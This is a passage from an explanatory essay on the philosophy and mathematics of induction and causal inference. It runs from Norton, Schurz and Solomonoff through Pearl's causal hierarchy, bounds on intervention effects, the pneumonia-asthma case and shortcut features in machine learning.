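The breakfast example violates that assumption on day 61, so the guarantee does not apply there. It can still apply when a hidden cause varies within the record. If the bad cook had stood in at random on one morning in ten, the bound would hold. The diner could then be confident of having found nearly the best rule available without knowing who was cooking, but that rule would still be wrong one morning in ten.

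### Norton's material theory of induction

Philosophers have also questioned whether induction needs a universal principle. Elliott Sober, whose argument Sterkenburg and Grünwald recount, found a logical slip in Hume. Every induction requires some assumption, but it doesn't follow that all inductions require the same one, just as it doesn't follow from everyone having a mother that one woman is everyone's mother.

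John Norton, a philosopher of science, built on a similar thought in his material theory of induction, which he introduced in 2003. He holds that facts about the subject matter, rather than any general rule, justify an induction. For example, a few samples of bismuth that melt at 271 °C are good evidence that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally share such properties. The same inference about wax would be poor, since "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, so their form cannot explain why only the first is good. Norton rejects even Bayesian updating as a universal scheme, whereas Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept general rules as long as the user supplies local assumptions.

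Critics say Norton's theory leads to an infinite regress. Chemists learned by induction that samples of an element behave alike, but that induction depended on other facts, which were also learned by induction, and so on. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite the philosopher Thomas Kelly and find it "far from clear" that Norton can escape the regress. Samir Okasha, who defends a similar local view, thinks the regress is less troubling than Hume's circle because no step relies on a single vast, untestable assumption about the whole world. Marc Lange has raised a different objection, citing historical cases in which scientists made inductions while knowing very little about the subject.

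The theory seems incomplete as an answer to Hume, but it is useful for finding blind spots, because a diner who uses it must say why 60 good bowls are a reason to expect another. A natural answer is that the same cook follows the same recipe every day. Once somebody has said that, anyone can call the kitchen and ask who is working tomorrow. The regress does little harm here, since the kitchen's answer is good enough for a decision about breakfast. However, the theory does not help a diner who has never considered that the cook matters, or who is sure of a licensing fact that is false.

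### Schurz's meta-induction

Schurz tries to show that no available method can do better than induction in the long run, rather than that induction will succeed. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, describes this as a refinement of an argument by Hans Reichenbach, who held that induction would work if any method did. Schurz applies induction to methods of prediction. A meta-inductivist tracks the success of every predictor they can consult, such as scientists, algorithms and fortune-tellers, and bases each new forecast on those records.

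Copying the current leader can fail. If exactly one of two predictors is right each day, and it is always the one the meta-inductivist did not copy, the meta-inductivist is never right, although one of the two predictors must be right at least half the time. Schurz's preferred method avoids this failure by averaging the forecasts, with more weight on predictors that have outperformed the meta-inductivist so far. For suitable ways of scoring graded forecasts, its average success approaches that of the best accessible predictor whatever sequence of events occurs, and the proof does not rely on assigning probabilities to the sequences.

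This seems to contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, and Wolpert and Schurz disagree about what to make of it. Wolpert accepts the mathematics but points out that the methods' average performance is still equal, since one method may beat another by a wide margin on a few sequences and lose slightly on many. In his view, conventional Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to prefer a method for winning such head-to-head comparisons, so Schurz has not solved Hume's problem. Schurz replies that in the long run, weighting all sequences evenly assigns probability zero to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction clearly beats inferior methods. These are also the worlds in which intelligent prediction has a chance, and he sees no reason to exclude them from the start. He concedes that meta-induction incurs a small loss in the short run.

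Wolpert also argues that for any method there are conditions under which it fails and its opposite succeeds. Schurz answers that his own theorem covers only predictors the meta-inductivist can consult. If the opposite method is among them and does best, the meta-inductivist will catch up with it. Wolpert and Schurz are defending different comparisons. Schurz's guarantee holds on every sequence, so results about averages cannot undermine it, but it only limits how far the meta-inductivist falls behind the other predictors and does not establish how accurate any of them will be.

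Because of that limit, the meta-inductivist will predict tasty oatmeal on day 61 if every available predictor does. Even a predictor that gets the change right might not help in time. Suppose that nine predictors always predict tasty oatmeal, while a tenth predicts tasty oatmeal through day 60 and burnt oatmeal after that. All ten have perfect scores after 60 mornings, so if they started with equal weights they still have them, and the combined forecast for day 61 is 90 percent tasty. The weights shift towards the tenth predictor only after the oatmeal is burnt. For the diner, that delay means one bad breakfast, but Russell's chicken was killed the first time its prediction failed.

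### Universal induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to consult every predictor that a computer could run. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so short programs count for most. If program i has weight wᵢ and assigns probability νᵢ(x) to the data x, the combined predictor ξ assigns

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),\qquad \log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)}-\log_2\frac{1}{\nu_i(x)}\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

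The second expression compares losses in bits. If a prediction gives a probability of 1/8 to what actually happens, the loss is three bits. The mixture's total loss is at most 100 bits more than that of a program with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long the data become.

Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend the approach, give an example of the preference. A function on the numbers 0 to 18 returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible outputs for 0. Most people expect the output 0, from the rule f(x) = x. The rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits but gives 9. Solomonoff's method gives the first rule more weight because its program is shorter.

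Which program is shorter depends on the programming language, just as whether the definition of "green" needs a date depended on which words Goodman's speakers grew up with. An earlier defence, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), answered the no-free-lunch theorems by observing that the real world has structure a general learner can exploit. Ebtekar and colleagues think that appeals to past success beg the question, given their result about learning a bias. They propose favouring programs that are short for someone who can draw on all the information they already have, such as the files on a computer and the contents of the web. They call such programs accessible and this stock of information a vantage point. Their main theorem is that, up to a fixed constant, another predictor can beat universal induction from that vantage point only to the extent that its code contains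 further information about the data. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information.

The best-known objection to universal induction is that no computer can run it. Hilary Putnam showed why in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that defeats it by working out its forecast at each step and choosing an outcome to which it gives a probability of at most one half. Another program can predict that sequence perfectly, so no computable predictor succeeds on every computable pattern. Universal induction avoids this result only because it is not computable. Its defenders treat it as an ideal to approximate, but Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that this advice is nearly empty. With a suitable choice of machine, any computable method counts as an approximation, and every approximation loses the universal reliability that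 made the ideal attractive. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations do not always converge on the same predictions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the preference for simplicity in modern machine learning looks like a neutral principle of method but is a substantive assumption about which models are good.

Ebtekar and colleagues concede that their predictor is not computable and that nobody can be sure it will predict accurately. Their guarantee, like Schurz's, is a limit on how much better a rival could do. In the kitchen example, the program "always tasty" is shorter than "tasty for 60 mornings, then burnt", which has to contain the number 60. Writing that number takes 11 bits in the code that Ebtekar and colleagues use for whole numbers. If the programs are otherwise equally long, the one that predicts the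 change starts with 1/2,048 of the other's weight, and 60 good bowls do not change the ratio. The ideal learner would therefore give the burnt bowl only slightly more probability than the diner would. If the learner also had the staff rota, short programs could look up the cook, but 60 mornings with the same cook contain no evidence that the cook makes a difference.

### What the theorems establish

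Like Goodman's riddle, the no-free-lunch theorems show that any prediction about cases outside the record depends on an assumption. The assumption may be explicit, such as a list of candidate rules, or hard to find, such as the tendencies of a training algorithm. A blind spot is a case where that assumption is false. The diner's rule was correct while the cook stayed, but no one could have learned from the notes that it depended on the cook.

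## Why observed data do not reveal a hidden common cause

The diner in the oatmeal example had the same cook throughout the record. A hidden cause may also vary during the record and make two of its columns correlate. The record then contains plenty of evidence that the columns are linked, but it does not show whether one influences the other or a hidden common cause influences both. As with the barometer, a forecaster can often ignore this difference, but it matters to someone who wants to change one thing to affect the other.

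### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the common cause principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Two events A and B are positively correlated if they happen together more often than they would by chance, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). According to the principle, when two events are correlated in this way, either A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. If C causes both and neither causes the other, then A and B must be independent among cases where C happened, and also among cases where it did not. Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" A from B.

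The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes Reichenbach's example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady are each ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9 percent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 percent. They eat at the same restaurants, where the food is bad on one night in ten. Each has an 80 percent chance of falling ill when the food is bad and a 10 percent chance on other nights. This accounts for the whole correlation, since 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.073. If the stage manager logs only the illnesses, the log will show the correlation without any record of the food that caused it.

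The principle has disputed exceptions. Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries, so high values of one go with high values of the other, although nobody thinks they share a cause. A common reply is that this is not a correlation in the relevant sense, because successive years are not independent draws from one distribution. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply would also exclude many standard examples, such as illness among actors, because an actor who is ill today will probably be ill tomorrow. Some measurements on pairs of quantum particles also seem to violate the principle. It remains a good guide for everyday correlations, but it allows three explanations and does not establish which is correct.

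### Structural causal models and do(X)

To compare the explanations, we need a precise way to write them down. A structural causal model is a set of equations saying how each variable is produced from its causes, with chance inputs. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, the model has recorded variables, background variables that come from outside it, a probability distribution over the background variables, and one equation for each recorded variable:

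$$v_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i,\,u_i)$$

Here paᵢ stands for the recorded variables that directly influence vᵢ, and uᵢ for the background variables that do. A background variable that appears in two equations is a hidden common cause. To generate one row of data, we draw the background variables at random and then compute each vᵢ from its equation, causes before effects.

The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the equation for X with the constant 1 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Researchers often draw a model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) describes the intervention as deleting all arrows that point into X. For the barometer, this deletes the arrow from air pressure to the needle but leaves the one from air pressure to rain.

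### Two models that give the same data

Suppose a school's records have two columns. X is 1 if a pupil went to tutoring, and Y is 1 if the pupil passed the exam. Half the pupils went to tutoring. Of these, 80 percent passed, compared with 20 percent of the others.

In model A, X is a fair coin, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and takes the opposite value otherwise, so tutoring makes a large difference to Y. In model B, a hidden fair coin U represents whether the pupil's family encourages schoolwork. U sets X, so encouraged pupils go to tutoring and the others do not. Y copies U, not X, with probability 0.8, so tutoring makes no difference to Y.

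| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tutored and passed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tutored and failed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Not tutored and passed | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Not tutored and failed | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(Y = 1) given X = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y = 1) given do(X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Now the school makes tutoring compulsory, which is do(X = 1). In model A, Y still copies X, so 80 percent pass. In model B, the equation for Y does not contain X. Y goes on copying U, which is 1 for half the pupils, so the pass rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, exactly what it was before. (A model in which Y is the coin and X copies it would also give the same data, but the exam comes after the tutoring, so the school can exclude it.)

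Data on more pupils would not help the school choose between A and B. Every possible row has the same probability under both models, so every possible table does too, and by Bayes' theorem the odds between them stay the same. With a million pupils, the school would know the 80 percent figure very precisely but be no closer to knowing whether tutoring works. Held-out testing would not help either, since the rule "tutored pupils pass" is right for 80 percent of pupils under both models. The green and grue hypotheses also fitted the data equally well, but anyone who waits until 2030 can tell them apart by looking at emeralds. Further observation cannot separate A from B as long as nothing changes in how pupils come to tutoring.

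### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into a three-level hierarchy according to the information needed to answer them.

| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How likely is a pupil who goes to tutoring to pass? |
| Intervention | Doing | How likely is a pupil to pass if the school makes everyone go? |
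| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would this pupil, who stayed away and failed, have passed with tutoring? |

A worked example by Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much observed outcomes can differ from the effects of intervening. A quarter of the patients with some disease have a natural resistance to it, which nobody records. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who takes it. Only resistant patients develop high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients who have it. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 percent survive, compared with 32 percent of the others, so the drug looks very effective. But if every patient took it, only 25 percent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 percent would. At the counterfactual level, which concerns particular patients, about 2 percent of those who went untreated and died would have lived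 if they had taken the drug.

Pearl writes that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observations alone, "regardless of how big the data". Bareinboim and colleagues turned this into the causal hierarchy theorem. A level of the hierarchy "collapses" for a given model if the facts at the level below are enough to answer every question at that level. According to the theorem, this almost never happens, in the technical sense that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over the possible models has zero probability of having a collapse. Models with a collapse do exist, for example one in which X is a coin flip and Y always equals X.

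The "almost" is needed only for the step from doing to imagining. From seeing to doing there are no exceptions, because every model has a rival with the same observations and different effects of intervention. If one recorded variable influences another, a rival in which a single hidden variable drives them all can reproduce the data, as model B does for model A. If no recorded variable influences any other, there is a rival with an influence that leaves no trace. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery are completely uncorrelated. It fits a treatment that does nothing. It also fits the following four equally common types of patient:

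| Type of patient | Do doctors treat them? |
|---|---|
| Recovers with or without treatment | Yes |
| Recovers with or without treatment | No |
| Recovers only with treatment | No |
| Never recovers | Yes |

Half the treated patients and half the untreated ones recover, but treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to 75 percent. So a lack of correlation does not show that a treatment has no effect.

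The theorem applies to someone who has only lower-level data and no causal assumptions, so it does not make causal inference impossible, as Bareinboim and colleagues point out. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarizes the need for such assumptions as "no causes in, no causes out". A record that includes the results of an intervention can show its average effect, but inferring counterfactuals from those results still requires causal assumptions. The gap between seeing and doing also exists in logs of sequential decisions, such as a hospital's treatment histories. For that setting, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs pairs of models that produce the same observations but differ in the effects of actions.

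### Whether data can verify a causal assumption

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove a version of this result that depends on which models count as close to each other, not on a probability distribution over models. This version avoids the objection that "probability zero" may mean little because nature does not pick causal models at random. It also leads to a result about what data can verify.

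A hypothesis counts as verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests, one for each sample size, that meets two conditions. If the hypothesis is false, the tests accept it no more often than some fixed error rate. If it is true, the chance that they accept it approaches 1 as the sample grows. For example, "this coin favours heads" is verifiable, but "this coin is exactly fair" is not, because a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5000001 produces almost the same data. In general, a verifiable hypothesis that is true of one distribution must also be true of all distributions close enough to it, so the distributions that satisfy it form what mathematicians call an open set.

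Ibeling and Icard show that the cases in which experiments settle all counterfactuals form a "meager" set, which contains no open set. No one could verify that they are in such a case, even with infinitely many ideal experiments and full knowledge of the order of the variables in time. So observation and experiment cannot verify any assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from experiments. Suppose that in a drug trial, half the patients given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may affect nobody, or it may cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering, and repeating the trial will not show which. Ibeling and Icard compare their result to the no-free-lunch theorems.

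The school example is enough to show the problem with inferring an action's effects from observed data. Models A and B produce the same distribution, so any test on the school's records will accept "tutoring works" equally often under both. A test that rarely accepts it when B is true will also rarely accept it when A is true.

### How much information is missing

In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures the gap between levels in bits. One construction amounts to a control panel with a master switch, m relays and m lamps (n = 2m + 1 variables). Every relay copies the master switch. A lamp is on if the master switch and all the relays wired to that lamp are on. In normal use, everything is on together half the time and off together the other half, whatever the wiring. But forcing one relay off turns off exactly the lamps wired to it.

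Each of the m² possible wires is either present or absent, so describing the effects of these interventions takes about m² bits, which is of order n². With ten relays and ten lamps, that is 100 bits, or about 10³⁰ possible wirings. Watching the panel provides none of those bits. If the wiring is random, a learner who only watches has at most a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of getting all the effects right. Ten experiments, each forcing one relay off, would be enough to determine them all.

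This is a worst case, built so that the variables never vary separately without intervention. Emadi also proves that the missing information shrinks to a constant, however many variables there are, if the causal graph is known, every combination of values sometimes occurs, and the chance inputs to different variables are independent. Hidden common causes violate the last condition. In another of Emadi's families, where pairs of variables share hidden causes, the number of missing bits grows in proportion to n, even for someone who knows the graph and where the hidden causes act.

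Finding the true model is sometimes unnecessary, because all the candidate models agree about the interventions that matter. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for checking this. The procedure picks an intervention on which the candidates disagree, carries it out on the real system, and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It repeats this until no intervention within a set cost limit would distinguish the remaining candidates. If the true model was among the original candidates, all those that remain correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention within the limit.

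The procedure was tested on image classifiers, using pictures of three handwritten digits whose ink colour varied with the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. After edits to a single digit, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26 percent of the time, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from shape-based ones. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image to certify how a network processed the digits. It failed when a network bypassed an internal component that every candidate model relied on. Certificates covering that component could then be wrong without any sign, and twenty further random interventions exposed only 69 percent of the invalid certificates. The certificates are therefore open to Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives.

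### What the data establish without causal assumptions

The school's record does narrow down the effect of compulsory tutoring. Half the pupils already go, and the new rule changes nothing for them. Those who go and pass are 40 percent of all pupils, so at least 40 percent will pass. The record does not show how the other half would do with tutoring. At worst all of them would fail, and at best all would pass, which would add 50 percentage points. In general,

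$$P(X{=}1,Y{=}1)\;\le\;P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1))\;\le\;P(X{=}1,Y{=}1)+P(X{=}0)$$

and here the pass rate must be between 0.4 and 0.9. Model A assumes that 80 percent of the other half would pass with tutoring, which gives 0.8. Model B assumes that 20 percent would, which gives 0.5. Bellot (2023), in *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence*, credits these limits to Charles Manski and James Robins and notes that they hold whatever the causal structure is.

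The limits differ by P(X = 0), the share of cases not observed under X = 1. If 95 percent of pupils already went to tutoring, the limits would be only five points apart. In the drug example, 29 percent of patients take the drug, so the limits are 71 points apart, at 21.5 and 92.5 percent. The true figure, 25 percent, is near the bottom of that range.

The same reasoning puts the pass rate without tutoring between 0.1 and 0.6. The effect of tutoring, meaning the difference between the two rates, could therefore be anything from −0.2 to 0.8. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) gives the general result that this interval always has width 1 and contains zero, so these limits alone can never show that a treatment helps. They do halve the range of −1 to 1 that was possible before seeing the data, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023)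 points out. That can be enough for a decision. For example, a school that needs a 95 percent pass rate knows that compulsory tutoring alone will not achieve it.

### Assumptions that close the gap

The range narrows under the modest assumption that tutoring never makes a pupil fail who would otherwise have passed. The 10 percent who passed without tutoring would then also pass with it, so the range becomes 0.5 to 0.9, and Model B is still possible.

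A common way to get a single number is to assume that the record includes every common cause of X and Y. The analyst compares treated and untreated cases that have the same value of the common cause Z, and then averages over how common each value is in the whole population. Pearl gives the formula:

$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

In the drug example, nobody recorded resistance, but it influences the doctors' choice only through blood pressure, so recording blood pressure is enough to find the correct survival rate. About 24 percent of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Among the other 76 percent, only 1.6 percent of those who take it survive. Weighting these two survival rates by group size gives the correct average of 25 percent. Without blood pressure records, a hospital would have only the misleading figure of 74 percent.

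The formula also works only if there are both treated and untreated cases for each value of Z. In model B, every encouraged pupil goes to tutoring and no other pupil does, so a school could not separate the effect of family encouragement from the effect of tutoring even if it recorded encouragement.

A known causal graph can sometimes identify an effect even when a common cause is missing from the record. Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie (2023), in *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality*, discuss smoking, tar in the lungs and cancer, with an unobserved gene that might cause both smoking and cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar, and the gene affects tar only through smoking, the graph meets Pearl's front-door criterion. An analyst can then estimate how smoking changes tar, estimate how tar changes cancer risk among people with the same smoking habits, and combine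 the two estimates. This method fails if smoking also causes cancer in some way that does not involve tar.

An instrument is a recorded variable that influences X, affects Y only through X, and shares no hidden cause with Y. Suppose the school had sent letters recommending tutoring to half its pupils, chosen by lottery, and 60 percent of those pupils attended, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If 56 percent of the pupils with letters passed and 44 percent of the others did, the letters raised attendance by 20 points and the pass rate by 12. If the letters discouraged nobody from attending, tutoring raised the pass rate by 12/20, or 60 points, among the pupils whom a letter persuaded to attend. If tutoring had no effect, the two groups would have passed at the same rate. The calculation would be wrong if the letters also led parents to supervise homework.

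The same data cannot in general confirm these assumptions. Pearl notes that the graph behind the adjustment formula fits every possible table of X, Y and Z, so it has no testable implications. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) concludes that when relevant variables may be missing and the causal mechanism is not fully known, observational data cannot determine the effect without further information and assumptions.

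Extra columns can still provide evidence for or against a hidden common cause. If family encouragement drives both attendance and results, the pupils who came to tutoring without a letter will on average be more encouraged than those who came after getting one, and they should pass more often. Equal pass rates in the two groups would be evidence against a hidden common cause, but conclusive only under a condition called faithfulness, which Bellot also relies on to tighten the limits. Faithfulness means that any independence between variables in the data follows from the causal graph, not from influences that happen to cancel exactly. Letters could produce such a cancellation if they also made parents supervise homework, which might raise the results of the less encouraged pupils just enough to hide the difference. Asking the parents whether this happened would help the school more than collecting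 another year of exam results.

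## How hidden causes make accurate predictors fail in use

A model that relies on a hidden common cause can still predict well, as a barometer does with rain. Suppose a model predicts an outcome y from recorded features x, and a hidden cause u also influences y. A model that fits the record well estimates

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_u P(y\mid x,u)\,P(u\mid x)$$

The first factor in the sum is the probability of the outcome for given values of x and u, and the second is how common each value of u is among cases with features x. As long as both stay the same, the predictions stay accurate, even if nobody knows that u exists.

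Models can also predict something well from its effects. Steve Horvath's epigenetic clock estimates people's age from chemical marks on their DNA. These marks cannot plausibly cause age, which is just elapsed time, as Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. The clock has still predicted age very well in groups it was not trained on, though less well for some ethnic groups missing from its training data.

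Such predictions can fail when the link between the hidden cause and the recorded variables changes. For example, a barometer falls when someone carries it up a mountain, whether or not rain is coming. The predictions can also fail because people act on them, as when a hospital uses predicted risk to decide whom to treat.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults, about 11 percent of whom had died. One program produced readable rules, for example that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 will survive. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that rule learning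 in this project also produced the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

The rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death described the data correctly. Caruana and colleagues explain that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. This care was a hidden cause of their survival because the models had no variable for it. Asthma led to the care, so the care was not a common cause of asthma and survival. The record therefore showed the combined effect of a dangerous condition and the treatment it prompted.

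A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that without intensive care, pneumonia kills 30 percent of patients with asthma and 12 percent of other patients. Every patient with asthma gets intensive care, which cuts their risk of death by three quarters, and nobody else does. The hospital then starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 10 percent.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
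|---|---|---|
| Risk without intensive care | 30% | 12% |
| Death rate in the record | 7.5% | 12% |
| Risk the model predicts | 7.5% | 12% |
| Decision under the new policy | Send home | Keep in hospital |
| Death rate under the new policy | 30% | 12% |

Of every 1,000 asthmatic patients, 300 now die instead of 75. The model correctly estimated the probability of death for asthmatic patients in the record, P(death | asthma), but the hospital needed the probability if they were not given intensive care, P(death | asthma, do(no intensive care)). Adding a column for intensive care would not have provided that number, because every asthmatic patient in the record received intensive care.

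Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model with the asthma rule is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. The model suits insurers because they want to know what happens to patients under the care they normally get.

The Pittsburgh researchers knew that their record contained only hospital patients. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) warns that any model built from it assumes low-risk patients would do no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues state a similar assumption and explain that the ideal experiment, sending randomly chosen patients home, would be unethical. A general warning could not identify the patients for whom the assumption was false, but the readable rule exposed one such group.

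The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided not to use them on patients. The researchers could have corrected the asthma pattern, for example by deleting the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks contained. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network could have recommended sending them home.

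Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable type of model on the same data. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

The model also predicted a lower risk for patients when nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble. Doctors probably skip this test when a patient looks healthy. If so, the doctor's impression is a hidden common cause of the missing test and the patient's survival. If a shortage of laboratory staff led doctors to skip the test for sick patients too, the model would underestimate those patients' risk.

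Predicting a broader outcome than death alone can reduce the problem. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper and colleagues (2005) counted death, severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as bad outcomes. A patient who survived because of intensive care may then no longer count as low-risk. But such a model partly predicts which patients doctors choose to admit to intensive care.

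### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the recorded data, but the link does not hold where people use the model. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin cancer images. Doctors often draw on the skin around a mole that worries them, so ink in a photograph predicts cancer. A model that relies on the ink may do badly in a clinic where doctors mark moles differently.

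Early models for detecting Covid-19 had a similar weakness. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 chest X-rays of Covid-19 patients and 1,069 pre-pandemic X-rays of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. A model trained on such data can separate the two groups by differences unrelated to disease, such as scanner settings or lettering at the edge of the image. The paper also describes work by DeGrave and colleagues (2021), who used heat maps and image-generating networks to show that Covid-19 models classified most images based on regions outside the lungs. The heat maps colour the parts of an image that seem to influence a model's answer.

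Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell dogs from cats after planting a shortcut, a faint watermark on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs. For comparison, they trained other networks with the watermark on half the photographs of each animal. They measured performance by AUC, here the chance that a network rates a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph.

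| Training photographs | AUC when the watermark favours dogs | AUC when it is equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark favours dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Watermark equally common | 0.89 | 0.89 |

A developer who had only the first kind of photograph would prefer the networks in the top row, even though they do much worse when the watermark carries no information. The task isn't medical, but the researchers controlled the watermark, so the drop in performance is strong evidence that the networks relied on it.

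In the same experiment, five popular heat-map methods strongly highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked images. The methods behaved much like a simple filter that finds edges in an image. A heat map that highlights an area outside the lungs is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on that area. A better test is to change the suspicious feature and check whether the predictions change.

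### Models that tie on held-out data

Many models can get nearly the same score on held-out data. The training data and the score do not determine how the chosen model will behave in other conditions, a problem machine learning researchers call underspecification. The model's behaviour in those conditions may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used to start its training.

The eight pneumonia models used between 6 and 46 variables, but their error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that it would take about 27,000 to 2.6 million cases to show a reliable difference between logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and one of the other models. Yet the models often made mistakes about different patients. Five of them each listed the 60 percent of test patients they rated most likely to survive, and 144 patients who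 died were on at least one list. Of these, 33 were on all five lists and 58 were on only one.

In the asthma calculation, two models with nearly equal errors lead to opposite decisions for asthmatic patients. Suppose 5 percent of patients have asthma. A model that uses the asthma column predicts a risk of 7.5 percent for them and 12 percent for everyone else, while a model without that column predicts 11.8 percent for everyone. Their mean squared errors are 0.1038 and 0.1039. A hospital that sends home patients with a predicted risk below 10 percent would send home every asthmatic patient if it used the first model and none if it used the second. A much larger test set would favour the first model, despite its greater danger, because it fits the record slightly better.

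The performance of Clark and colleagues' networks also varied more when conditions changed. They trained 25 networks on the photographs in which the watermark was more common on dogs, using five random starting points for each of five random divisions of the data. The standard deviation of the AUC was 0.006 on held-out photographs of the same kind and 0.027 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Some of this variation comes from the different divisions of the data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the starting point.

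### One change in the data, three possible causes

Researchers often classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change. Butler and colleagues describe four basic types and add that several usually occur together in healthcare.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | The patients are older |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | P(x) | A new treatment changes patients' prospects |
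| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | A disease is more common but has the same symptoms |
| Anti-causal feature shift | P(x given y) | P(y) | A new scanner makes the same disease look different |

This classification describes the data but doesn't explain them. Butler and colleagues point out that P(y given x) can change because a causal mechanism has changed, because a hidden cause has become more or less common, or because a different selection of people enters the record. All three can produce the same statistical pattern.

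The asthma figures can illustrate this, with a few more invented numbers. Suppose that under intensive care, pneumonia kills 5 percent of patients with mild asthma and 20 percent of those with severe asthma, and that the record does not include severity. At the original hospital one asthmatic patient in six has severe asthma, which gives the recorded death rate of 7.5 percent. At a second hospital the recorded rate is 15 percent. Any of these differences would account for it:

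| Difference at the second hospital | Why the recorded rate is 15% | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care only halves the risk | Half of 30% is 15% | Examine the care |
| Two thirds of asthmatic patients have severe asthma | ⅓ × 5% + ⅔ × 20% = 15% | Record severity |
| The hospital admits every severe case but only one mild case in ten | Two thirds of those admitted are severe cases | Follow the patients it turns away |

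Selective admission would reduce the number of asthmatic patients in the hospital's records, but so would a low rate of asthma in the area. As with the two models of tutoring, the staff could not tell which explanation is correct from more rows of the same data. They would have to look at the intensive care unit, the patients' medical histories or the admission rules.

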